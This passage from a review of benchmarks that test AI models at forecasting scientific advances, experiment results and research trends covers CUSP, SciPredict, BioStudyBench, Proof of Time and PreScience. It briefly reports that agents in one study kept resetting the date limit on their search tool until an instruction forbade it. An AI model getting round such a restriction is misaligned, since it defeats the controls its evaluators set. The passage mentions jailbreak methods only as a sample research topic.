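| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.02 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.18 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.26 | 0.178 |
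| GPT-OSS 20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.86 | 0.336 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.49 | 0.500 |
| Random guessing | – | 50% | 25% | – | – |

The models did about as well as a coin toss at predicting whether an advance would happen. Most leaned heavily towards one answer. Llama 3.3 answered Yes to 93% of the true statements and 91% of the altered ones, while GPT-OSS answered Yes to only 18% and 22%. GPT-5.4 was less lopsided, at 64% and 60%, but it also barely distinguished true statements from altered ones. Because 57% of the statements are altered, always answering No would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the six models.

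Models did much better at choosing the method, but the question states that some method works and what it achieves, so they only have to recognise the most promising approach. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options, which may differ in style from the right one. A wording-only test like the one Paleka and colleagues ran with DeBERTa would show how much of GPT-5.4's 79.2% could come from clues in the wording.

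A language model with web access rates each design on how well it matches the real method, how detailed it is, how novel it is and how feasible it is. The grade is the average of these four ratings, though only the first measures prediction. GPT-5.4 averaged 6.2 for detail but 3.3 for matching the real method, which on the grading scale means roughly the right area without the key specifics. The other models averaged between 2.1 and 2.3 for the match. The grades are not very reliable, since their correlation with human grades was only 0.34 on a sample of 60 answers.

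A predicted date scores e^(−0.1*m*), where *m* is the number of months between it and the real date. The exact month scores 1, a miss of six months scores 0.55 and a miss of a year scores 0.30. Every model tended to predict dates that were too late. Over the whole set, the median error was 4 months for Llama 3.3, 14 for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model named the exact month more than 4% of the time.

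One case from DeepSeek R1 shows the same mix of strengths and weaknesses. The question was about a system that would score highly on three AI benchmarks with fewer than 355 billion parameters, which GLM-4.5 did in August 2025. DeepSeek R1 correctly predicted that this would happen, rejected a harder version of the claim and picked the right method. But it put the date at July 2026, 11 months late.

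### The knowledge gap and the forecasting gap

A model may forecast badly because it doesn't know the latest research or because it can't work out what the research will lead to. To separate these causes, CUSP tested four of the models, including GPT-5.4, on 500 randomly chosen advances with no search, with web search limited to before the cutoff, and with unrestricted web search. The cutoff seems to be each model's own knowledge cutoff, because GPT-5.4 did nearly as well with limited search as with unrestricted search on advances from before that date.

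The team then defines two gaps:

- knowledge gap = score with limited search − score with no search
- forecasting gap = score with unrestricted search − score with limited search

These are GPT-5.4's results on the 123 advances published after its cutoff.

| Measure | No search | Limited search | Unrestricted search | Knowledge gap | Forecasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 64% | 81% | 98% | +17 points | +17 points |
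| Altered statements rejected | 46% | 30% | 30% | −16 points | 0 |
| Right method chosen | 82% | 77% | 92% | −5 points | +15 points |
| Design (out of 10) | 5.06 | 5.29 | 5.43 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Date score | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 | +0.07 | +0.44 |

When models predicted dates, letting them read earlier research closed only 0.07 of the 0.51 difference between forecasting from memory and looking up the answer. The CUSP team concludes that more knowledge doesn't make models good at forecasting science.

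The first two rows show that limited search made GPT-5.4 accept 17 points more of the true statements, but also 16 points more of the altered ones. It therefore answered Yes more often without getting better at telling them apart.

The forecasting gap is also a poor measure of how badly a model forecasts. Nobody in August 2025 could have named the exact month of every coming advance, so even a perfect forecaster would have a gap. It is unknown how much of the 0.44 gap better forecasting could close. Being worse at looking things up also shrinks the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap for dates was only 0.12, largely because it scored 0.39 with unrestricted search.

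There is very little evidence for the team's claim that important advances are harder to foresee. For GPT-5.4's designs, the forecasting gap rises from 0.06 points for the least-cited papers to 0.88 for the most-cited, but the most-cited group has only two papers. DeepSeek R1 has 51 papers in that group, and its gap is smallest there.

### Do the date limits hold?

CUSP has no frozen archive, so its limited search is open to the leaks that El Lahib and colleagues and Paleka and colleagues found. Its automatic leakage check covers only the designs. The check fails an answer only for naming something released after the cutoff, so a model can pass by describing a later method without naming it.

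Leaks of later information through the search limit would probably strengthen the team's conclusion about dates, though. They would make the limited-search score of 0.31 too high, so the true knowledge gap would be smaller than 0.07 and the true forecasting gap larger than 0.44. Too strict a limit would have the opposite effect, because it would hide legitimate evidence. GPT-5.4 improved only slightly on dates, and not by a statistically significant amount, which suggests that it found few leaked answers.

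CUSP also seems to date some advances too late, although its team looks for the earliest date in several databases, including preprint servers. One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's high-scoring designs answered a question about EchoPrime, an AI system that interprets heart ultrasound videos. The question asks for a method by November 2025, but EchoPrime's developers had posted a preprint in October 2024, three months before the model's stated cutoff, so the design may be partly recalled from training data.

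### Why the predicted dates look late

The date questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026. They leave out advances that people expected but that hadn't happened by then, and this omission alone can make a good forecaster's predicted dates look too late.

Suppose that 39 advances will arrive over the next 39 months, one a month, and a forecaster knows this but doesn't know their order. A sensible guess for each is month 20. If researchers build a benchmark after seven months, it contains only the first seven advances, which arrived in month 4 on average, so the forecaster looks 16 months late on average. For the 32 advances left out, the same guess is 3.5 months early on average, and over all 39 the errors cancel out.

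Much the same applies to GPT-5.4, because the set ends seven months after its cutoff. Its late predictions may still reflect a real bias, but CUSP can't show this without also counting advances that didn't happen.

The wording of the questions may also push the models' predicted dates later. One published question asks by which date "in the future" an AI system will reach 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. An AI system had already reached that score in June 2025, before GPT-5.4's cutoff, so a model with that cutoff that took the question literally would have to give too late a date. This could help explain why Llama 3.3, whose cutoff comes before every advance in the set, beat newer models on dates, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o has an even earlier cutoff and scored lowest.

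Llama 3.3's lead may not reflect much foresight, because its predictions cluster around the middle of 2025. If the advances were spread evenly over the 27 months, answering June 2025 every time would score about 0.53 and have a median error of four months, close to Llama's results. The CUSP paper acknowledges that favouring a particular date can inflate scores, but still treats the lateness as a bias that all the models share.

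Always giving the average date, around February 2025, would do slightly better still, at about 0.55. But this isn't a fair baseline, because someone forecasting from December 2023 could work out that average only by knowing which advances would happen and when the test would end.

### True claims and altered ones

Selection also affects the questions about whether an advance would happen. The true statements all describe something a published paper reported, and the false ones are the same kind of claim with a detail changed. In one pair, about thin films that block electromagnetic interference, the true version is that a method will achieve about 70 decibels of shielding at a thickness of one micrometre by October 2025, and the false version changes the figure to 75.

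A careful forecaster might give these claims a 10% and a 6% chance, since few results that precise arrive by a given month. Both forecasts would count as No, so one would be right and the other wrong. The forecaster would score 50% on such pairs, the same as a coin toss, despite correctly judging the first claim more likely. CUSP's questions are therefore a poor test of a more useful skill, telling promising research directions from dead ends. Testing that skill would require real projects that failed, which seldom appear in *Nature*.

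Some of the altered statements may be true. Grok-3 checked that the abstract no longer directly supports each one, but a claim can be true without being in the abstract. One question is whether a method will show that interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effects of an oxide support "for particle sizes below 2 nm". The alteration is the size limit, which isn't in the abstract, so the expected answer is No. GPT-5.4 answered Yes, which CUSP counts as an error, but Yes is at least defensible because, according to the abstract, the theory applies to single atoms as well as nanoparticles.

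Models had trouble with these statements even when they could look up the answers. With unrestricted search on the 500 advances, GPT-5.4 accepted 97% of the true statements but also 68% of the altered ones. Its accuracy was 65% with both kinds weighted equally, and the other three models scored between 61% and 79%. Some of these mistakes come from careless reading, and others may come from doubtful answer keys, so a score near 50% without search can't be attributed entirely to poor forecasting.

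### People, live questions and newer models

Expert forecasts on the same questions would help show how predictable these advances were. CUSP's human study is too narrow for this, because it covers only 100 AI-related events and compares people only with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the lowest scores of the six models on designs and dates, so the comparison is weak evidence about GPT-5.4. AI is also an atypical field, where the models' average date score was 0.46, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 in the other named fields.

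The CUSP team has also collected live questions, which avoid the selection problem, in what it calls a Time Capsule. They cover the subject of the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics, global carbon dioxide emissions in 2027 and future scores on AI benchmarks, among other topics. In April 2026, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools was 56.8%, and GPT-5.4 predicted that it would reach 63% by October.

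The newest model in CUSP's published results is GPT-5.4, and the other five date from 2025 or earlier. The results don't show how well the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5 can forecast science, and those models' knowledge cutoffs are too late for a fair test on the existing questions.

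## Predicting the results of experiments: SciPredict, BioStudyBench and machine-learning studies

CUSP covers whether and when a scientific advance will happen. A narrower task is to predict what one experiment will find from a description of its methods. Biologists have run tests of this kind since 1994 in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years, laboratories that are about to determine the shapes of proteins give the organisers the proteins' sequences. Teams predict the shapes before the laboratories release their measurements, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

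These blind tests are persuasive because nobody can look up the answers, every team gets the same proteins, and the measurements don't depend on anyone's opinion of the methods. When Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of the other teams in 2020, it was hard to argue that it had been given the answers.

Extending CASP's method to all of science would require laboratories in every field to hold back their results. Newer benchmarks instead use published experiments and rely on knowledge cutoffs and restricted search to hide the outcomes.

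### Separating the set-up from the result

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 tasks built from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025. The tasks cover 33 fields, with half in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. For each paper, a specialist wrote separate descriptions of the set-up, the measurements the researchers took (without the values) and useful background knowledge, along with a question and its correct answer. Other specialists then checked each task and removed any whose description of the set-up stated the answer. The work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per task.

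In one physics task, researchers use lasers to trap and cool rubidium atoms and send them out in a slow, continuous beam. Given a description of the lasers, magnetic fields and detector, the model must predict how the flow of atoms and the temperature of the beam will change when the researchers increase the power of the trapping lasers. The correct answer is that the flow increases but the temperature barely changes. Another language model marks the response, using one criterion for the flow and one for the temperature.

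About a third of the tasks need a written answer like this one. Another 40% are multiple choice with three or four options, and the rest need a number within a set range. One numerical task is to predict how far an optical device's output will drift in 16 minutes, and any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels counts as correct. The original paper gave no margin of error, so the task's writers used a default of 0.8 decibels either way.

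The set-up sometimes still reveals part of the result. In a multiple-choice question about copper compressed by lasers, one of the four options is that the shock waves were uneven. According to the set-up, the researchers had confirmed that the compression was symmetric, so a careful reader can rule out that option without knowing any physics.

### Models against human experts

Sehwag and colleagues tested 15 models without web search, because a search could have found the papers. A separate group of experts answered the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the experts and some of the models.

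| | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5 | 26.1 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.1 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 20.6 |
| Human experts | 23.2 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5 | 17.0 | 16.7 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 14.7 |

These scores are low even for a hard test. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%.

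It isn't clear that any model beat the experts. Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard gives Gemini 3 Pro's score a margin of error of ±1.9 points, but this covers only the variation between three runs on the same questions. A different set of 405 questions could easily have changed Gemini's score or the experts' by four points. Almost all of Gemini's lead comes from chemistry. On biology and physics together, it got about 25% right and the experts about 24%.

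The experts may not have been the best people to answer every question. About three quarters had doctorates, and Sehwag and colleagues matched them to questions by field. However, they list zoology among the specialisms of the people who answered particle-physics questions.

OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, so its training data could include some of the benchmark's earlier papers, though its score doesn't suggest that it memorised many of them. As with CUSP, the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 are too recent for a fair test.

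### Background knowledge and confidence

Giving models the experts' background notes raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, with gains of 1.2 to 5.8 points depending on the model. When models wrote their own notes first, most did worse than with no notes. When Sehwag and colleagues edited the experts' notes to remove facts that each model already knew, accuracy usually fell. So the notes seem to help partly by showing models which facts matter.

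The experts' facts may leak the result, because the experts chose them after reading it. According to one of the two notes for the rubidium task, this kind of design gives a high flow of atoms at a much lower temperature than older sources. This is close to the paper's finding, and an expert would probably not have singled it out before the experiment.

Models were also poor at judging when they were likely to be right. Both the models and the experts rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Models got about 20% right whatever rating they gave. The experts got about 5% right on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. Since the experts were right only 20% of the time overall, they can't have given the top rating to more than about a fifth of the questions. The 80% figure is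 therefore less certain than their overall score.

Like the experts, the models were more accurate on questions that the experts had rated as predictable. A laboratory could therefore get some use out of a model's predictions by having a specialist decide which ones to take seriously.

### BioStudyBench: working from data that already exist

Finding out how the rubidium beam would behave required a new experiment, but many biomedical studies analyse data that others have already collected and published. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) tested whether agents could reach the same findings as 25 such studies.

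BioStudyBench mostly tests data analysis. In the earlier example of UK growth, an agent that could download all the data behind the ONS's estimate could calculate second-quarter growth instead of forecasting it. BioStudyBench also includes a run in which the model gets no data and has to predict the finding, and only that run resembles the other tests in this section.

Li and colleagues began with 404,019 records of biomedical papers that first appeared between July and September 2026. All eight models they tested have stated knowledge cutoffs of June 2026 or earlier. Language models narrowed the records to 2,131 studies that used existing data and made one checkable claim. The researchers then removed findings that GPT-6 Sol could guess from the question alone. After they checked the science and whether the data could be accessed, 25 tasks remained.

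The agent gets a neutrally worded question and the name of a public data source. It must find and download the files, work out what the variables mean and write its own analysis, within 300 turns and 90 minutes. It passes if its main estimate falls inside the paper's 95% confidence interval. If the paper reports only an association, the agent must match its direction and statistical significance.

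Agents can search the scientific literature, but the tools return only records from before the cutoff and block the paper itself. General web search is off. The software checks every date twice because some databases fill in a missing day and month as 1 January, so a paper from September 2026 could otherwise pass as one from the start of the year. None of the 8,071 records the tools returned had a date after the cutoff.

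Each model attempted every task three times with data and three times without.

| Model | Passed without data | Passed with data and tools | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 117 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 85 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 81 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 64 |
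| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 43 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 97 |

The top three models are effectively tied, since Claude Opus 5.5 passed one fewer of its 75 runs than the other two. The scores without data look surprisingly high for findings that no model should have read about. The screening probably made these scores lower than they would be on ordinary studies. Across all 2,131 shortlisted papers, GPT-6 Sol's numerical guesses fell inside the paper's confidence interval 52% of the time.

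Some failures had little to do with statistics. In a study of magnesium and depression, GLM 5.3 calculated almost exactly the paper's figure and correctly wrote in its report that there was no significant association, but then entered the direction as "negative" in the answer form. GPT-6 Luna couldn't get data on deaths after medical procedures from a US government database, so it declined to give an estimate.

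Other failures came from reasonable differences in method. GLM 5.3 calculated that administration typically made up 20.4% of non-profit hospitals' costs, while the paper reported 17.9%. The agent had also tried a different column of the accounts, which gave 17.4%, but reported that figure only as a secondary check.

### Which research idea will work better?

Results in machine learning are easier to collect in bulk, because papers report them as scores on standard benchmarks. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used these scores to build pairs of competing research ideas. One pair compares two methods for jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety rules). A model reads descriptions of both ideas, without any results, and predicts which one did better on most of the benchmarks.

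Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper's results, to keep the conditions comparable. People checked the 1,585 test pairs. Each pair includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, which Wen and colleagues give as GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff.

In their system, an agent finds and summarises papers from before that date. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs, then picks the winner. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 51% to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy only from 45% to 54%.

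Search helped only when it drew on the full text of papers. On 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 without further training scored 42% without search, 39% with abstracts and 53% with summaries of whole papers. Researchers often revise preprints after posting them, so filtering papers by first publication date could let in some later results. El Lahib and colleagues found the same problem with web pages.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes this doubtful. They show the model each pair in both orders and count it as correct only if both answers are right. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) points out that random guessing scores only 25% under this rule. A model that picked at random but made the same pick in both orders would score 50%. GPT-4.1's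 51% could therefore reflect some real skill, offset by answers that changed with the order.

Twenty-five researchers in natural-language processing judged 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five people on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best person on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raises the human score to 27 pairs. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote is encouraging but could be luck.

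### Checks for shortcuts

A model could often do well on this test without understanding the ideas, by picking the newer one, because researchers usually publish a method when it beats older ones. Wen and colleagues compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won and pairs where it lost, and found little difference. The system slightly favoured longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it.

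They also had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts, such as preferring ideas with more complicated mathematics, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a shortcut favoured the winning idea and 68.5% of the time when it didn't. The system may therefore use some of these cues, or features correlated with them, but they can't explain most of its accuracy.

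Unpublished results provide a cleaner test because no model can have read them. Wen and colleagues tested their system on ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the new idea beat the standard method, since always choosing the more frequent winner might have scored just as high.

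Mule and colleagues later trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on pairs from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% on their own test, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The training and test pairs cover the same years, so this test doesn't measure how well the model forecasts later research. On newer pairs from outside language processing, the model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. Their best result on Wen and colleagues' test set was 67.5%, above untrained GPT-4.1 but below the trained system's 77%.

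### Learning from experiment logs

Two studies from October 2026 used researchers' own logs instead of published papers. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine machine-learning projects and tested whether Claude Opus 5 could predict how much a proposed change, such as a different learning-rate schedule, would improve or harm the result.

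Showing Opus 5 earlier experiments from the same project raised the average rank correlation between its predictions and the real results from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other projects helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different set of tests. Past records mattered more than the choice of model. In a comparison of 13 models on one project, the worst model with records scored 0.64, while the best model without them scored 0.62. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

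Records of past experiments can mislead a forecaster that copies the results of similar ones. Switching to variants of a training method called Muon had improved the model in several projects, so a simple statistical method predicted an improvement of 0.018 in another project, Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made its model worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without seeing the records, predicted that the model would get worse by 0.035.

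*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 497,000 logged programs to predict what a machine-learning program will print when it runs, including error messages and scores. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best model without this training. Some of this lead comes from familiarity with the tasks, because the new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training data. Copying the score of the most similar logged program gave a figure within 5% of the real one 55.6% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the trained model and 18.6% for the best model without this training.

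Both studies hold back some experiments at random or by type, without setting a forecast date. They test whether a model can predict an experiment it hasn't seen, which is useful for deciding what to run next, but they don't show how well it would predict next year's research.

### What the published record leaves out

Another advantage of logs over papers is that they include failures. Journals publish relatively few experiments that found nothing (publication bias). Ko and colleagues kept programs that crashed, because a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the ones an agent most needs to be warned about.

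On Li and colleagues' shortlist, GPT-6 Sol, given only the question, correctly predicted the direction and significance of 83% of the 1,673 findings that reported an effect, but only 16% of the 101 that reported none. Its overall accuracy was about 79% because 94% of the findings reported an effect. If half had reported none, the same success rates would have given an accuracy of about 50%.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to publication bias in what the model has learned. Predicting an effect nearly every time is also the sensible strategy on a test like this one, but it is a poor one for a laboratory deciding which experiments to run, since many of those experiments will find no effect and never be published.

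A frozen archive doesn't solve this problem, because unpublished results were never in it. Suppose ten laboratories test a drug that does nothing, one gets a positive result by chance, and only that one publishes. An agent searching the archive finds only the positive trial. If a benchmark question is based on that paper, a forecaster who gave the drug a 10% chance of success gets a Brier score of 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible, even though 10% was a good estimate of the chance that another laboratory would get a positive result. The wrong answer stays in the benchmark unless someone repeats the experiment and the benchmark's makers correct the answer.

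Researchers can reach different answers from the same data. Li and colleagues cite *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. A benchmark that took its answer from any one of those teams would mark many of the others wrong. A related problem in machine-learning papers is that researchers often put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning the ones they compare it with.

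CASP has a milder version of the same gap, since a protein drops out if nobody measures its structure in time. But its organisers choose the proteins before anyone knows how accurate the predictions are. Other fields could similarly register experiments before they begin, as researchers already do for many clinical trials, and score forecasts on all of them, published or not. Forecasters would have to wait for the results, as in any live test.

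## Proof of Time and PreScience: forecasting from a frozen record of papers

Besides the results of experiments, a forecaster might predict other things about research, such as which papers people will cite, who will work with whom and which topics will grow. Public databases record all of this with dates, so researchers can use older entries as evidence and newer ones as answers. Two benchmarks from early 2026 do this: *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

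### Papers in a sandbox

Proof of Time gives an agent a sandbox with no internet access, containing papers, researchers' publication histories and AI leaderboards stored as of a forecast date. The agent can search only these files, and can analyse them with Python. Most questions are about ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing.

- Citations (600 questions): pick which of four 2025 papers will have the most citations, rank all four, or place a paper in a range such as 10 to 50.
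- Awards (319): predict whether a paper will win a best-paper or outstanding-paper award, appear at the main conference without one, or go into Findings, a companion volume.
- Researchers (158): use a professor's papers from 2021 to 2024 to predict their field, or pick out their 2025 paper from its title and abstract.
- Benchmark scores (45): predict which 20-point range an AI model's score will fall in.

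That makes 1,122 questions. The paper reports more than 30,000 instances, which probably include repeated attempts at the same questions, since eleven models answering every question at three step budgets would produce about 37,000 answers.

Ye and colleagues set the forecast date at January 2025 for every model except GPT-5.2, which has a date of 1 September because its training data runs to 31 August 2025. NAACL and ACL had met by then, so GPT-5.2's training data could include their papers and awards. It got 28.7% of the 2025 award questions right, compared with 32.0% for GPT-5.1, so it probably hadn't memorised many of the winners. January seems too early for Claude Opus 4.5, because Ajith and colleagues list its knowledge cutoff as May 2025.

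The stored files also include citation counts as of October 2025 for papers from 2021 to 2024, so they cover about nine months of citations after the January forecast date. An agent could use these counts to see which topics became popular during 2025.

### Agents against direct answers

Each model answered the questions both from the prompt alone and as an agent in the sandbox. The table compares average accuracy in these two settings, with agents allowed up to 50 messages.

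| Questions | Effect of using an agent |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Accuracy rose from near zero to about two thirds |
| Citations | Accuracy rose by about 10 points |
| Awards | Little change |
| Benchmark scores | Near the maximum with or without tools |

The agent's large gain on questions about researchers mostly reflects its access to the files. A model answering directly had to recall the professor's publication history from training. FABench's comparison with and without tools has the same limitation. A better test of the agent itself would include the publication list in the direct prompt. Some of these questions also involve little forecasting, because the model only has to match a finished abstract to its author.

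When a model's direct answers were already fairly accurate, using an agent with tools often lowered its score. Ye and colleagues conclude that agents are mainly useful for recovering from poor first guesses. Agents also often used 10 to 100 times as much text as direct answers, so even a small gain could require much more computation.

Larger step budgets helped every model. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the eleven models when prompted with detailed instructions for using the tools.

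| Model | 15 messages | 30 messages | 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.2 | 44.8 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7 | 55.6 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 26.7 | 44.3 | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7 | 28.2 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.9 | 39.3 | 40.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.9 | 25.9 | 31.0 |

Much of the improvement may come from agents having time to finish. Random guessing would get roughly 20% right, so poor judgement alone can't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2.9%. Gemini 3 Pro reviewed 1,759 agent runs. Of these, 29% hit the message limit before giving an answer, often after repeating the same searches. About half of the finished runs were correct. Gemini 3 Pro attributed 38% of the wrong answers to bad reasoning and 36% to trouble finding or reading the files. It also labelled 43% of the correct runs as partly due to luck or guessing. These labels call for some caution because Gemini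 3 Pro was also one of the models being tested.

Awards were among the hardest outcomes to predict. Accuracy on the 2025 papers ranged from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 33.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four categories. To check whether the models were relying on memory, Ye and colleagues included 197 papers from before the forecast date, whose awards the models could have read about. Seven of the eleven models did worse on these than on the 2025 papers, so they don't seem to have relied much on remembered awards, although the older set may have been harder.

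### Changing the date on the search tool

Proof of Time keeps the date of the evidence fixed. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) varied that date to test how much an agent depends on what its search tool can reach. They took abstracts of papers behind famous scientific breakthroughs, removed half the words at random and asked an agent to fill the gaps with help from Google. They cut off the search results three years before the paper's publication, at publication or three years after it.

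The scores below measure how close the completed abstract was in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. With its gaps unfilled, the abstract already scored about 0.66.

| Model | Papers from | Search stops 3 years before | At publication | 3 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2003 | 0.764 | 0.689 | 0.677 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2015 | 0.659 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2003 | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.886 |
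| GPT-4 Turbo | 2015 | 0.833 | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4o | 2003 | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o | 2015 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.928 |

An agent that relied on search should improve once the search can reach the paper. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved on the 2015 papers but got worse on those from 2003. GPT-4o scored above 0.91 whatever the date. Each year has at most about 20 papers, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

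The stronger models probably did well without search because their training data covered these breakthroughs. One abstract was about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans identified from remains in a Siberian cave. With search limited to before 2004, the agent found nothing. It wrote that the discovery must have come later, then completed the text from its own knowledge. Xian and colleagues treat this ability to work around the search cutoff as a strength, which it is for a writing assistant, but in a forecasting test, answering from memory would be a leak.

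The agents also tended to reset the date limit, so Xian and colleagues had to add an instruction forbidding it. A sandbox like the one in Proof of Time avoids this problem.

### PreScience's record of AI research

Ajith and colleagues collected 97,820 AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between October 2023 and September 2025. The first year is for training and the second for testing. The dataset also includes the main works these papers build on and their authors' earlier papers, for a total of about 502,000.

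Each of the 97,820 records gives the authors' publication and citation counts as they stood when the paper appeared, so a forecaster can't see that a little-known author from 2024 became famous in 2025, as they could in today's version of the same database.

Ai2, the research institute that led the project, described four tasks in its announcement, *PreScience* (2026), and a revised version of the paper has seven. Three of them involve ranking people or papers. For these, the table gives the share of items near the top of the ranking that are correct. For example, if a paper has four other authors to find, the score is the share of the top four names that are right.

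| Task | Best standard method | Program written by an agent | GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a first author's co-authors on their next paper | 28% | 34% | 32% |
| Find the earlier papers a team will build on | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| Find the earlier papers that later work will combine with a given paper | 16% | 19% | 17% |

For the middle column, Claude Opus 4.7 spent 12 hours per task writing and testing ranking programs. Its best program for predicting co-authors counts past collaborations, adds co-authors of co-authors and gives less weight to people who haven't published recently. The program makes forecasts without a language model, yet it did at least as well as GPT-5 searching the records itself. The GPT-5 agent answered only 500 cases per task, which gives margins of error of two to three points, so most of the differences between its scores and the programs' could be due to chance.

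Counting past collaborations can't predict when two researchers will work together for the first time, and Ai2 reported that none of its original methods could do so reliably.

Another task is to predict a paper's citations in its first 12 months. The best program was off by 4.3 citations on average, a large error given that the average test paper gets 5.8. The remaining two forecasting tasks are to predict how much the share of papers on a topic, or on a pair of topics, will change from one year to the next. The best simple methods explained 17% of the variation across 202 topics and 19% across 4,334 pairs.

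### Writing the abstract of a future paper

In the seventh task, a model writes the title and abstract of a real future paper, given the few earlier papers that paper draws on most. GPT-5 grades the result from 1 to 10 on how closely it matches the real title and abstract. Copying one of the earlier papers scores 4.31, and paraphrasing the real abstract scores 10.

GPT-5 averaged 5.64 when it answered directly and 5.86 as an agent that could search the whole record up to the paper's date, at about three times the cost. The comparison is fairer than the one in Proof of Time because the direct model also gets relevant evidence. Adding the authors' recent papers to the direct prompt raised its score to 5.72, so the agent's own searching added only a little more.

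In one case the agent scored 9. The real paper, from September 2025, found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that indicates whether it has enough information to answer a question. The agent proposed looking for almost the same pattern and using it to make the model decline questions it lacks the information to answer. Much of the idea was already in the agent's starting papers, which included one on how models internally represent true and false statements and another on how they represent questions that have no answer.

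A forecaster in 2024 wouldn't have had that list of starting papers. Choosing them is a separate PreScience task, on which the best systems got only 6% or 7% right. The list also reveals a lot. In a test on 984 papers, giving GPT-5 the full reference list of about 35 works, instead of three, raised its score from 5.62 to 6.89.

GPT-5 may also favour its own writing. On a sample of 1,000 papers, it graded its own output 0.62 points above Claude Opus 4.5's. When Claude Opus 4.5 did the grading, GPT-5 still led, but by only 0.10 points, so whether the gap is large enough to matter depends on the judge.

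Remembering papers from training probably had little effect on these scores. GPT-5's knowledge cutoff comes just before the test year, and the three newer models that Ajith and colleagues checked did about as well on papers from the month after their cutoffs as on papers from the month before.

### A simulated year of research

Ajith and colleagues chained three of the tasks together to simulate AI research from October 2024 to September 2025. Each simulated day went as follows.

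1. The software drew the number of new papers, around 250, and the size of each team from the previous year's figures.
2. It predicted who would be on each team.
3. It chose the earlier papers each team would build on.
4. GPT-5 wrote a title and abstract from those papers.
5. The software added the new papers to the record, so later teams could build on them.

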